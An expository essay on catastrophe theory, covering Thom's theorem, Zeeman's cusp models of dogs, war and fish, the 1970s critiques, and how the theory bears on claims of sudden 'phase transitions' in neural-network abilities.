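# Catastrophe theory's rise and fall in the 1970s, and what it teaches about "phase transitions" in AI

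## How catastrophe theory describes a sudden change

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways smoothly changing causes can produce sudden effects. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and presented it in his 1972 book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman popularized it and used it to model frightened dogs, prison riots, wars and stock-market crashes. Starting in 1977, other mathematicians attacked many of these models, arguing that they relied on a theorem without meeting its conditions, and the theory lost much of its following in biology and the social sciences.

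Many artificial intelligence researchers now use a related term, "phase transition", when a neural network gains an ability quickly, either during training or between one model size and the next. Physicists use the term for events such as boiling. The label matters for safety. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that if abilities arrive without any prior signal, a model could move into a more dangerous class before anyone has prepared for it. Nobody appears to have compared catastrophe theory and AI phase transitions at length, but the same questions apply to both: whether anyone has derived the jump from a mathematical model, whether data could refute the claim, and what the claim supports in an argument about risk. Most of the mathematics needed to answer them can be explained with one toy and one equation.

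### A disk and two rubber bands

Zeeman described the toy in *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article in *Scientific American*. A cardboard disk turns on a pivot at its centre. Two rubber bands, each about as long unstretched as the disk is wide, are attached to the same point near its rim. A pin fixes the other end of one band to the board. The experimenter holds the free end of the other band and moves it slowly around on the opposite side of the disk. Small hand movements usually turn the disk only slightly, but at certain positions a tiny movement makes it swing to the other side. Marking all these positions traces a diamond with inward-curving sides and four sharp points, or cusps.

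The two numbers that describe the hand's position are the *control variables*, which somebody sets from outside and varies slowly. The angle of the disk is the *behaviour variable*, which responds to the controls. The *potential* is the energy stored in the bands. For any fixed position of the hand, one can graph this energy against the angle of the disk. Friction brings the disk to rest at a local minimum of the graph, which need not be the deepest one. *The Catastrophe Machine* (Phillips, 2000) gives a simpler picture, in which someone slowly tilts a container with two wells and a ball resting in one of them. Past a certain tilt, that well disappears and the ball rolls into the other.

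When the hand is outside the diamond, the energy graph has one trough. As the hand moves in across one edge of a cusp, a second trough forms beside the first. The disk stays in the first trough even after the second becomes deeper, because a hump lies between them. At the far edge of the cusp, the hump and the first trough merge and disappear, and the disk swings to the new trough. When the hand moves back, the disk does not swing at the far edge, but only when the hand reaches the edge where it first came in.

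This description assumes that the hand moves slowly and the disk responds quickly. *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* (Jones, 1975) makes the assumption explicit by dividing a system's variables into fast ones (the behaviour) and slow ones (the controls). If the two speeds are too similar, the system trails somewhere near its resting states instead of staying at them.

### The cusp in numbers

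Near the cusp closest to the disk, the machine behaves like a standard formula that Thom and Zeeman called the cusp catastrophe:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

Here V is the potential, x is the behaviour variable, and a and b are the controls. The system can rest only where the graph of V is level, which means where its slope is zero:

x³ − bx − a = 0

A cubic equation like this has either one real solution or three (two of which coincide in borderline cases). When there are three, the outer two are troughs and the middle one is the hump. The number changes where a trough meets the hump, and at such a point the curvature of V, which is 3x² − b, is zero as well. Putting b = 3x² into the cubic gives a = −2x³, and eliminating x between these two leaves a relation between the controls alone:

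27a² = 4b³

On a map with a and b as its axes this is a pair of curves, the fold lines, which meet in a sharp point at a = b = 0. Between them the system has two possible resting states, and elsewhere it has one. (Letters and signs vary from author to author. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, swaps a with b and reverses both signs, so the same curve appears there as 4a³ + 27b² = 0.)

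Now hold b at 3 and vary a. The table lists where V is level.

| a | Lower trough | Hump | Upper trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −2 | −2 | merged with upper trough at 1 | merged with hump at 1 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 2 | merged with hump at −1 | merged with lower trough at −1 | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

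At a = −3, the system rests near x = −2.10. As a slowly increases, an upper trough opens once a passes −2, but the system stays in the lower trough and drifts upward with it. At a = 1 the upper trough is much deeper, but the system is still in the lower one, at x = −1.53. At a = 2 the cubic factorises into (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The lower trough has merged with the hump at x = −1, and the system moves to the only remaining trough, at x = 2. An arbitrarily small change in a has moved x by 3. If a then slowly decreases, the system does not jump back at a = 2. It stays in the upper trough, passing x = 1.73 at a = 0 and reaching x = 1 at a = −2, where that trough disappears and the system drops to x = −2.

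If b is −1 instead, the cubic becomes x³ + x − a = 0. Because x³ + x always rises with x, each value of a has exactly one resting state. As a goes from −2 to 2, x moves continuously from −1 to 1, and it retraces the same path when a goes back to −2.

Changing a moves the behaviour up or down, and b determines whether it moves smoothly or in jumps. Zeeman called a the *normal factor* and b the *splitting factor*. In many of his examples, including the dog caught between rage and fear, he drew the axes diagonally, as two conflicting factors. For the dog, a then corresponds roughly to the difference between rage and fear, and b to their combined strength.

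The splitting factor b also determines the size of the jump and the gap between the two values of a at which jumps occur. For positive b, the jump has length √(3b) and the gap is 4(b/3)^(3/2). When b = 3, the jump is 3 and the gap is 4. When b = 0.75, the jump is 1.5 and the gap is 0.5, so reducing b to a quarter halves the jump but reduces the gap to an eighth. An experimenter with coarse control over a could easily see the jump and miss the gap.

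### Five signs of a cusp

The example above has all five properties that Zeeman associated with the cusp. The sudden jump is the move from −1 to 2. *Hysteresis* means that the upward and downward jumps happen at different control values, here 2 and −2. *Bimodality* means that the distribution of behaviour measured under the same controls has two separate peaks. If many copies of the system with different histories are all set to a = 0, their readings cluster near −1.73 and 1.73. The existence of the two resting states themselves is called *bistability*. The middle of the range is inaccessible because, with b = 3, a trough requires 3x² > 3. No resting state therefore lies between −1 and 1, and the system can only pass through that range.

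In divergence, a small early difference between two systems becomes a large one without either system jumping. For example, two systems both start with b = −1, but a is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other, so they rest at about 0.1 and −0.1. If b then rises slowly to 3 in both while a stays fixed, they finish near 1.75 and −1.75.

Zeeman advised looking for the other four signs whenever one appeared, and treating a process that showed more than one as a candidate for the cusp. This seems a fair way to find candidates, but the signs vary a good deal in how strongly they support a cusp. Jones illustrates bimodality with the difference in weight between the males and females of a species, which produces two peaks although no animal jumps from one to the other. A sudden jump on its own also proves little, because with b = −0.01 the formula gives a single smooth curve whose slope at a = 0 is 100,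 and coarse measurements of that curve would look just like a jump.

Hysteresis is harder to imitate, though a slow-responding system will also lag behind a control that changes too quickly. Sweeping the control more slowly distinguishes the two. A gap caused only by lag then shrinks towards zero, while the cusp's gap in an undisturbed system shrinks only to its fixed width, which is 4 here.

### Two rules for when the jump comes

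So far the system has stayed in its trough until the trough vanished. This is the delay rule, which Diener and Poston call the perfect delay convention in *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*. Under the Maxwell rule, named after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, the system instead always occupies the deepest trough. With b = 3, the two troughs are equally deep at a = 0, so the state jumps between −1.73 and 1.73 at that point whether a is rising or falling, and there is no hysteresis.

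Boiling ordinarily follows the Maxwell rule, so water boils and steam condenses at the same temperature and pressure. Zeeman attributed this to the model's averaging over a great many particles. But one can carefully heat water well past its boiling point or cool vapour below its dew point, and the substance then follows its old trough towards the fold line. Physicists have used this effect in bubble chambers and cloud chambers to detect subatomic particles.

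Which rule fits depends on how strong random disturbances are compared with the height of the hump. With b = 3, the hump stands 2.25 above the trough where the system starts at a = 0, about 0.78 above it at a = 1, and level with it at a = 2. A system that never receives a kick large enough to carry it over the hump stays in that trough until a = 2. One that receives such kicks often, compared with the time the experiment takes, settles mostly in the deeper trough and switches near a = 0. Other systems can switch anywhere between these values, so the formula alone does not determine when the jump happens.

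The rules also differ in how much warning precedes a jump. Diener and Poston note that in most such systems a displacement from the minimum dies away exponentially, in the simplest case at a rate equal to the curvature at the minimum. Under the delay rule, that curvature falls from 6 at a = 0 to zero at a = 2, so the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as the jump approaches. Under the Maxwell rule, the jump comes while the curvature is still 6.

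### Thom's theorem

A theorem of Thom's explains why we should expect this particular formula, with its fourth power, to appear in real systems if certain conditions hold.

The system must settle into a local minimum of a potential that depends smoothly on the behaviour variables and a small number of controls. The family of potentials produced by varying the controls must also be *generic*, a property that almost every family has and that small changes preserve. More precisely, according to Robbin, any potential has a generic one as close to it as one likes, and every potential close enough to a generic one is also generic. Under these conditions, a smooth change of coordinates near any equilibrium point turns the potential into one of a short list of standard forms. This change may bend and stretch the controls, bend and stretch the behaviour variables in a way that depends on the controls,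 and add to the potential any amount that depends only on the controls. For two controls, the standard forms are an ordinary level point, where nothing sudden happens; the fold, where one trough meets one hump; and the cusp.

Counting conditions shows why the list is so short. A point in the cusp picture has three coordinates, x, a and b. Requiring the slope of V to be zero leaves a surface of points. Requiring zero curvature as well leaves a curve on that surface, the fold. If the third derivative must also be zero, only isolated points remain, the cusps. The fourth derivative could vanish at the same point only by coincidence, and an arbitrarily small change to the potential would destroy that coincidence. *Catastrophe Theory* (Hertzsch, 2025) illustrates the idea in its simplest form with the function x³, which has one level point, at zero. Subtracting a tiny multiple of x splits that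 point into a hump and a trough, while adding the same amount removes it. The family x³ + ux is stable even though x³ alone is not, because a small disturbance only turns one member of the family into another.

Up to four controls, the same reasoning gives seven forms in which something sudden can happen.

| Form | Controls | Behaviour variables | Core of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³ |
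| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴ |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵ |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ |

No form in the table needs more than two behaviour variables, which is probably the most surprising part of the result. Hertzsch explains that for k behaviour variables all to take part in a sudden change, k(k + 1)/2 second derivatives must vanish together. For three variables that makes six conditions, which take at least six controls to meet. A system may therefore have any number of internal variables (Zeeman's example was the billions of neurons in a brain), but if it has four controls or fewer, one or two well-chosen variables are enough to describe its behaviour near a jump. This would appeal to a modeller who does not know the mechanism. Jones stressed that one never has to know what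 the potential is or what it represents, only that it exists.

The same generality limits what the theorem provides. It guarantees that well-chosen variables exist but doesn't identify them. It also gives no scale, because the change of coordinates can stretch distances. The values 2 and −2 in the worked example belong to the standard form, and for a real system somebody has to measure or derive the change of coordinates before there is any number to check. The result is also local, holding only in a neighbourhood of unstated size. Near a fold that lies far from any cusp point, it establishes that a trough disappears but not where the system will land. It doesn't determine whether the delay rule or the Maxwell rule applies, so it doesn't determine when the jump happens. Thom's list also covers only jumps between states of rest. Zeeman acknowledged that the brain also has rhythms, which are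 cycles, and that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between those.

None of this does much harm for the rubber-band machine. Robbin admits to having no good formula for the energy of the bands and uses a simplified one. This is legitimate as long as one can deform the true potential into the simple one through potentials that are all generic. Physics establishes that the machine has a potential, but for a dog or a stock market this is an assumption. Jones, though an advocate of the theory, already placed many applications "at the stage of metaphor or simile".

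### Phase transitions in physics

Physicists were studying sudden changes long before Thom, and they define a *phase transition* strictly, as a non-smooth change in a system's large-scale behaviour that becomes exact only as the system's size goes to infinity. In a finite system, as Lavie and colleagues explain in an introduction to the subject, measurable quantities typically vary smoothly with the controls, though the change can be steep. Physicists call a behaviour variable that distinguishes the phases an *order parameter*.

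A numerical example with the cusp shows why infinite size is needed. Suppose a system of size Λ takes the value x with a probability proportional to exp(−ΛV(x)), so x is more likely to be where V is lower. Set b = 3 and a = 0.01, which makes the upper trough deeper than the lower one by about 0.035. For Λ = 1, the probability peak at the upper trough is about 4% higher than the peak at the lower one. For Λ = 100 it is about 32 times as high, and for Λ = 10,000 about 10¹⁵⁰ times. At any finite size, the average of x still changes smoothly as a passes through zero, but the change happens over a narrower range as Λ grows. In the limit of infinite size, the average jumps from −1.73 to 1.73 exactly at a = 0, which is the Maxwell rule. A glass of water holds about 10²⁵ molecules, which is so close to the limit that nobody can measure the difference.

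The simplest theory of such transitions is *mean-field* theory, which treats each part of a system as if it responded to the average of all the others. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau's version writes the potential as a polynomial in the order parameter m. Lavie and colleagues give its general form, and with the cubic term left out (a shift in the zero point of m removes it) the part that matters is

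hm + rm²/2 + um⁴/4

With u = 1, r = −b and h = −a, this is the cusp. Physicists use different terms for different paths across the map of a and b. If a passes through zero while b is positive, the result is a *first-order* transition, in which the order parameter x jumps. If a stays at zero while b rises through zero, the result is a *second-order* transition, in which x stays at 0 until b reaches 0 and then grows as √b, so the onset is sharp but there is no jump. If a passes through zero while b is negative, the result is a *crossover*, which may be rapid but is smooth even in an infinite system and does not count as a phase transition.

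Zeeman used the same map for liquids and gases, with temperature and pressure as the controls and density as the behaviour. The tip of the cusp is the critical point. If temperature and pressure follow a path around it, liquid can turn into gas without boiling.

The two ideas differ even though they share a formula. Zeeman's machine has a cusp, but it consists of one disk, with no size that could go to infinity, and it jumps because a trough has vanished. Mean-field theory ignores local fluctuations, which can alter how real materials behave near a critical point.

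### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters* or weights. A *loss* function measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers on a set of training examples. In each *training step*, a computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this procedure, called *gradient descent*, many times. *Scale* refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. If the loss is treated as a potential and training as a ball rolling downhill, the number of steps measures time. It is not a control variable, because a control variable is held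 nearly still while the system settles. The amount of training data can serve as a control, and Lavie and colleagues use it that way when they compare small networks trained on different numbers of examples. The potential in their theory is a function of one or two order parameters that summarise what the network has learned. They point out that the path of training does not follow the slope of this potential, because gradient descent works on the individual weights.

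## Thom's and Zeeman's case for the theory

Thom first applied his theorem to embryos. An embryo begins as a mass of cells that look alike and ends up with skin, muscle and nerve in the right places, a process biologists call morphogenesis. Thom was a topologist, a mathematician who studies the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching, and he had won the Fields Medal in 1958 for his work in topology. He set out his approach to morphogenesis in a 1969 paper, *Topological Models in Biology*, and at greater length in his 1972 book. He wrote the book between 1964 and 1968, according to *Topology and biology* (2018).

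### Forms before mechanisms

Thom began with the fact that the same forms keep recurring in nature. No two embryos get exactly the same warmth, food or supply of chemicals, yet almost all of them grow the same organs in the same order. A form that the slightest disturbance could destroy would hardly ever recur, so the forms we see must be able to survive small disturbances. If so, the theorem limits which forms are possible, and a mathematician can list them before any biologist has worked out the chemistry.

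Suppose the chemistry of each cell settles into a resting state, and that the state depends on where the cell lies and how old the embryo is. Three coordinates of space and one of time make four controls. This is why a list that stops at four controls seemed long enough for biology. Zeeman pointed out that no process governed only by position and time can need more. (Critics later objected to treating time as a control.)

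An invented example shows how such a list could help an anatomist. In a flat sheet of tissue, the normal factor a rises smoothly from left to right, the splitting factor b falls smoothly from top to bottom, and every cell sits in the deepest trough of the cusp formula. Where b is 3, cells just to the left of the line a = 0 rest at −1.73 and cells just to the right rest at 1.73, so a sharp border separates two kinds of tissue even though neither factor changes sharply anywhere. Further down, where b is 0.75, the cells on either side of the border differ by half as much, and below the line b = 0 there is no border. An anatomist who saw a border fade and end in this way would have reason to suspect a cusp without knowing which chemicals a and b stood for.

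Thom gave the fullest defence of this way of working in his paper "Structuralism and biology". *A New Way to apply Mathematics?* (Deakin, 2006) summarises his argument. Deakin had reviewed Thom's book, corresponded with him and organised his visit to Australia in 1976. According to the summary, mathematics had done much more for physics and astronomy than for biology and the social sciences. Thom thought that biologists and social scientists were asking the wrong questions, trying to measure things when they would have done better to classify them.

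Thom took the word "structuralism" from linguistics and anthropology. Deakin illustrates it with marriage rules. In many traditional societies, everyone belongs to a clan, which determines which clan they may marry into and which clan their children will join. Among the Kariera of north-western Australia, for example, the sons of a Karimera man are Burung, and their sons are Karimera again. A few axioms about clans, marriage and descent imply that every such system is an example of an algebraic structure called a permutation group. The axioms specify what the possible systems are and which one a given society has, but they don't explain why the Kariera have one system and their neighbours another. Thom hoped that somebody could extract similar axioms from the experimental data of embryology and deduce the rest.

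In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, Thom described catastrophe theory as probably the first coherent attempt since Aristotle's logic at a theory of analogy. He said that scientists who complained that it offered only analogies or metaphors had correctly stated its purpose, which was to classify every possible type of analogous situation. Thom would not have taken Deakin's description of such theories as "descriptive rather than predictive" as a criticism. Presumably he would not have been troubled by Jones's remark that many applications were still metaphors either.

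This argument has some merit. If a bent beam and a frightened animal both have a cusp, the resemblance is exact in certain respects, and somebody who has studied the beam knows what to look for in the animal. But Thom's confidence in form over mechanism could also mislead him. He clashed with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, apparently at the same meeting where he presented "Structuralism and biology". Thom argued that expecting the genetic code to explain morphogenesis was like expecting to understand an unknown language after deciphering its alphabet, and Crick concluded that Thom did not understand how science worked.

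Deakin sides with Crick on this point. Some genes switch others on and off at particular times, much as a computer program carries out an instruction only if some condition holds, and development proceeds through this switching. Even the comparison with languages was wrong, because the scholars who deciphered the ancient Hittite script recognised an Indo-European language and could translate it. Deakin still thinks that biology and the social sciences have too many interacting variables for simple, accurate predictive models, and that a mathematical account of them will need something like Thom's programme.

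### Zeeman and the "inexact" sciences

Zeeman had broader ambitions. He opened his *Scientific American* article by saying that Newton's calculus had given scientists their best models for 300 years but could describe only smooth change. Catastrophe theory would describe abrupt change. He expected its most important uses to be in biology and the social sciences, which he called "inexact" and for which it could supply a mathematical language.

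His examples from physics gave readers good reason to take the theory seriously. A strip of cardboard squeezed lengthwise between two fingers buckles upward or downward. If it has buckled upward, pressing on the top does little at first, and then the strip snaps down. The squeeze is the splitting factor and the pressure on top is the normal factor. Engineers had known the mechanics of buckling since Leonhard Euler's work in the 18th century, so nobody had to assume that the strip had a potential.

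The theory also produced new results in optics. A caustic is a bright pattern that appears when a curved surface focuses light, such as the curve on the surface of coffee in a sunlit cup. Thom proved that stationary caustics can have only three kinds of singular point. Michael Berry, a physicist at Bristol, used the umbilic catastrophes to predict new effects in caustics and fluid flow, then confirmed them by experiment.

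Zeeman also claimed much more than these examples could support. He first stated the theorem with its main condition, that the process minimises or maximises some function. He then dropped the condition and told readers that any continuously changing force with an abrupt effect must be described by a catastrophe. The omission makes no difference for a beam, which meets the condition, but most of the article was about animals and people, whose behaviour may not.

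### The dog

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had proposed that two conflicting drives, rage and fear, govern aggression in dogs, and that an observer can read both from a dog's face. A dog opens its mouth wider or bares its teeth more as its rage grows, and lays its ears flatter as its fear grows. Zeeman used rage and fear as his control variables. For the behaviour variable, he ranked a dog's possible actions from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack.

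An angry dog that is not afraid will probably attack, a frightened dog that is not angry will probably run away, and a dog that is neither will do something unrelated to fighting. Zeeman said that neutral behaviour is the least likely response from a dog that is both angry and frightened, so the two drives do not simply cancel. The dog may attack or flee, so a graph of how likely each behaviour is has two peaks with a dip between them. These peaks correspond to the troughs in a graph of energy.

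The two control factors show why the drives don't cancel. Zeeman gave no formula for the dog, but with invented numbers one could write the normal factor (the difference between rage and fear) and the splitting factor (their combined strength) as

a = 2(rage − fear)

b = rage + fear − 4

Equal amounts of rage and fear cancel in a but add up in b. If both are 1, then a = 0 and b = −2, and the only resting state is the neutral one, x = 0. If both are 3.5, a is still 0 but b is 3. The dog now has resting states at x = −1.73 (flight) and x = 1.73 (attack), and the neutral state is an unstable point between them.

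The same formulas show what happens to an angry dog as it becomes more afraid. In the table, rage stays at 3 while fear rises slowly from zero.

| Fear | a | b | Behaviour x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | 1, then a jump to −2 |

At 3.5, fear already exceeds rage, yet the dog is almost as aggressive as it was at the start. At 4 it breaks off and runs, which Zeeman called a flight catastrophe. If the fear then subsides, the dog keeps retreating until fear has fallen to about 2.6, and only then attacks again. An observer may therefore need to know the dog's recent moods, as well as its present rage and fear, to predict what it will do. If a calm dog becomes angry and afraid at the same rate, small differences in its mood as it passes the tip of the cusp determine whether it attacks or retreats.

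The model neatly summarises what people already believed about dogs. Zeeman cited Lorenz for the idea that the two drives can be measured, but he did not report any measurements comparing dogs' ears and mouths with their behaviour. He inferred the whole folded surface from the observation that behaviour has two peaks for some combinations of rage and fear. He called the result a phenomenological model and acknowledged that it could not yet be said to explain why the dog behaves as it does.

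As an explanation, Zeeman suggested that a mood is an attractor in the brain, probably in the limbic system. An attractor is a state, or cycle of states, to which a dynamical system such as a network of neurons returns after a disturbance. A mood would change suddenly when its attractor lost stability and another took over. This would give the dog something equivalent to the energy of the rubber bands. But nobody had derived that equivalent from the behavior of neurons, so the explanation of the dog's jump rested on an analogy with systems for which such a derivation existed.

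### From arguments to anorexia

Zeeman applied the dog model to people with few changes. Two people arguing become angry and afraid, and beyond a certain point they can no longer discuss the matter calmly and must either press harder or give way. He therefore advised stating your case and leaving, so that the other person can calm down. In a similar model with anxiety and frustration as controls, sympathy fails to release someone from self-pity, but a sarcastic remark succeeds by making them angry. He also sketched models of this kind for the decision to go to war and the behaviour of stock markets.

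The most elaborate model, which Zeeman developed with the British psychotherapist J. Hevesi, concerned anorexia nervosa. After roughly two years of obsessive fasting, many patients begin to alternate between fasting and gorging. Zeeman read this as a hysteresis loop that never passes through normal eating. Hunger was the normal factor, and the abnormality of the patient's attitude to food was the splitting factor. The cusp cannot add a third resting state between two others, but the butterfly, which has four controls, can. The third control was the patient's loss of self-control, measured by loss of weight, and the fourth was reassurance, which Hevesi provided while the patient was in a trance. Enough reassurance would create a middle state from which the patient could return to normal eating. Zeeman wrote that this usually happened after about two weeks, around the seventh trance.

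This goes further than the dog example, because it recommends a treatment. Zeeman's evidence was a survey of 1,000 patients in which only Hevesi's said they had been completely cured. Even if all of them were right, the survey would support the therapy more than the butterfly model, because a different theory of why Hevesi's reassurance helped could also fit the recoveries.

### The fish, and a test

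Zeeman's model of territorial fish was easier to test. It covered certain tropical fish that keep permanent nests on coral reefs. The controls were the size of an intruding fish and the distance from the nest, and the behaviour again ranged from flight to attack. A fish that meets a larger rival far from home flees towards its nest and turns to fight only when it crosses a "defence" perimeter. A fish that starts at its nest chases the intruder outward and gives up only at an "attack" perimeter. Because each state persists until its trough disappears, the fleeing fish turns late and the chasing fish gives up late, so the defence perimeter should be smaller than the attack perimeter. Zeeman added that both perimeters should depend on the intruder's size, and that a larger intruder could come closer to the nest before provoking a fight.

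Biologists tested this on a different species in Lake Opinicon, Ontario. *Spatial aspects of nest defence by pumpkinseed sunfish Lepomis gibbosus* describes three colonies of nesting males during the 1976 to 1978 breeding seasons. An observer standing in shallow water moved a painted silhouette of a fish sideways into the nest, held it over the centre for three seconds and withdrew it at the same speed. Each male faced two silhouettes a day and saw each one six times.

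The males defended one boundary against an approaching intruder and another against a retreating one, which the researchers counted as evidence for Zeeman's cusp. The size of the silhouette made no difference, which contradicted Zeeman.

The second result matters more than it may seem to. A gap between two perimeters needs only one control and two folds. A cusp also needs a second control that can widen or close the gap, and Zeeman had named the intruder's size as that control. Some other quantity may have been the second control (the attack perimeter changed over the breeding cycle while the defence perimeter stayed the same), but that would be a new model that would need a separate test.

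Reaction time could also account for some of the gap. When the researchers varied the silhouette's speed, they found that a male responded a fixed time after the intruder reached a fixed distance. Suppose, for example, that the true boundary is 50 cm from the nest, the delay is half a second and the silhouette moves at 20 cm per second. The male will react when an approaching silhouette has reached 40 cm, and break off when a departing one has reached 60 cm, so a single boundary will look like two. Halving the speed would halve any gap that comes only from lag. Zeeman deserves credit for a risky prediction that partly succeeded, but the sunfish work does not establish a cusp.

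### Where Thom and Zeeman disagreed

Zeeman thought the theory needed tests like this. He ended his article by looking forward to a decade of experiments, and said that no one could judge the method's true worth until then. In embryology, experiments by J. Cooke and T. Elsdale of the Medical Research Council already appeared to confirm some of his predictions.

Thom cared much less about such results. In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, the economist J. Barkley Rosser (2003) writes that Zeeman produced most of the quantitative studies that critics later attacked, while Thom remained the theory's abstract theorist and philosopher. In 1975 Thom wrote that catastrophe theory could not answer the great metaphysical problems, but that it favoured a view of the universe as a continual battle between archetypes. He associated this view with the Greek philosopher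 Heraclitus, whom he had quoted at the head of several chapters of his book. He later accepted much of the criticism of the applied models.

Thom and Zeeman argued with each other in print before most outsiders had noticed the theory. The proceedings of a 1974 dynamical systems meeting at Warwick, Zeeman's university, include Thom's "Answer to Christopher Zeeman's Reply".

Zeeman's claims were easier to refute than Thom's. If somebody measured a thousand dogs and found no cusp, Zeeman's model of the dog would be wrong, but Thom could say that dogs belong elsewhere in the classification, or outside it. That flexibility also makes Thom's position less useful for predicting what a particular dog will do. The popular appeal of catastrophe theory probably depended on combining Thom's generality with Zeeman's promise of prediction.

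### How the theory spread

Much of the mathematics predated the excitement of the 1970s. Rosser notes that the mathematician Hassler Whitney had described the fold and the cusp in 1955, and credits Bernard Malgrange (1966) and John Mather (1968) with rigorous proofs of Thom's theorem. Thom developed the biological side at the Serbelloni meetings, small gatherings where the embryologist C. H. Waddington hoped to create a theoretical biology. The two were corresponding by January 1967, when Waddington wrote to point out that he had priority for one of Thom's ideas.

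Zeeman made Warwick the theory's centre in the English-speaking world and, according to Rosser, coined its name. Zeeman explained that people call sudden effects catastrophes when they know the forces behind them are continuous and so do not expect a sudden result. Rosser suspects the word sounded milder in France, where people use it for minor social blunders.

News of the theory had reached Deakin in Australia by 1973. Zeeman published his stock exchange model in 1974, and an English translation of Thom's book by Zeeman's Warwick colleague David Fowler appeared in 1975. *Newsweek* covered the theory on 19 January 1976, three months before Zeeman's article in *Scientific American*. In *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976), the Rutgers mathematician Héctor Sussmann cited the *Newsweek* article and was already questioning the applications to politics, sociology and economics.

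Publicity for catastrophe theory probably peaked in the spring of 1977, when Zeeman lectured at Northwestern University near Chicago. In a review quoted by Today in Science History, the mathematician Stephen Smale recalled that the notice for the lecture described the theory as the most important development in mathematics since the invention of calculus.

Rosser speculates that the 1970s were receptive to catastrophe theory because the idea of huge, sudden change appealed to many people, especially dissident intellectuals. He suggests that common radical political movements and sharp rises in food and oil prices early in the decade made the idea appealing, but gives no direct evidence. His explanation fits the timing of the magazine coverage better than that of the theory itself, since Thom had finished writing his book by 1968.

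A more practical reason is that the theory was easy to pick up. Zeeman told his readers that they could apply the seven forms without following the proof. A researcher could draw a cusp with only a behaviour that sometimes jumped and two plausible causes. The early applications Rosser lists were varied. In 1975, J. C. Amson used a cusp to relate the density of cities to rent and "opulence", and A. I. Mees used a butterfly to model the revival of cities in medieval Europe. A year later, A. G. Wilson modelled travellers' choice of transport as a fold.

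## The critics' case against the applications

The critics were troubled by how easy it was to draw a cusp. Sussmann published a long article on the theory in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 1975, and a paper on its uses in politics and economics a year later. In February 1977 he and another Rutgers mathematician, Raphael Zahler, released a preprint attacking the biological and social applications. Tim Poston noted in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978) that the preprint circulated widely. The journalist Gina Kolata reported the dispute in *Science* that spring, under a headline about an emperor with no clothes. Zahler and Sussmann made their case in *Nature* later that year, and the final version of the preprint ran to a hundred pages in *Synthese* in 1978.

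The critics objected to how the theory was used and did not claim that the proofs of Thom's theorem were wrong. Rosser notes that even Zahler and Sussmann accepted applications in physics and engineering, where a modeller can derive the catastrophe from known laws. They rejected what Zeeman and his followers concluded about governments, prisons and animals, for which no such laws existed.

### The war model

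In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) used a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard as their test case. The model's control variables are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and its behaviour variable is the level of military action. A serious threat and a low cost lead to strong action, while a slight threat and a high cost lead to weak action. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves, and a government that follows opinion may switch suddenly from one camp's policy to the other's.

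Sussmann and Zahler replied that a catastrophe of this kind only restates that a discontinuity exists. They argued that the model used no deep mathematics, that its hypotheses were ambiguous or far-fetched, and that better and simpler tools were available.

One can test the first of these charges by building a war model without Thom's theorem. Suppose every citizen favours some level of military action on a scale from 0 to 10. The doves' preferences form a bell curve centred on 3, the hawks' form one centred on 6, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The government shifts its policy a little at a time towards whichever nearby level has more support. It begins at the doves' peak. As the threat grows, doves turn into hawks, but the doves' peak remains a peak for a surprisingly long time. If the two centres lie 2m standard deviations apart, it vanishes when the ratio of hawks to doves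 reaches

((m − s)/(m + s)) × e^(2ms), where s = √(m² − 1)

Here m is 1.5 and the ratio is about 4.2, so the government stays dovish until hawks make up 81% of the public. Its policy then rises to the hawks' level and does not come back down until their share has fallen to 19%. If the two centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, there is only one peak and policy changes smoothly.

This exercise supports the critics on one point. Ordinary calculus produces the jump, the hysteresis and something very like a splitting factor (the distance between the camps), so a modeller could get everything the theorem contributes more easily without it. The two peaks were also assumed from the start, so they are not a discovery.

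But "only a restatement" goes too far, because the gap between 81% and 19% follows from the way the government responds to opinion, not from the observation that opinion sometimes splits. Someone with polls and a scale of military action could look for this gap. A government that always adopted the most popular policy would switch at 50% in both directions. The prediction of a gap therefore depends entirely on the choice between these two rules, which the theorem leaves open. The local rule can also give absurd results, for which "far-fetched" seems a fair description. With the camps four standard deviations apart, the government would remain dovish until nearly 99% of the public were hawks.

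The mathematician Ian Stewart, who taught at Warwick and wrote a textbook on the theory with Poston, replied in *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications* (1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. Stewart agreed that Thom's theorem does not describe every kind of discontinuous relationship, but thought it showed that some kinds are more fundamental than others and so sensible to try first. "None of this proves anything nor is it meant to," he added. This is a reasonable defence of the cusp as a first guess, though a much more modest claim than Zeeman had made in *Scientific American*.

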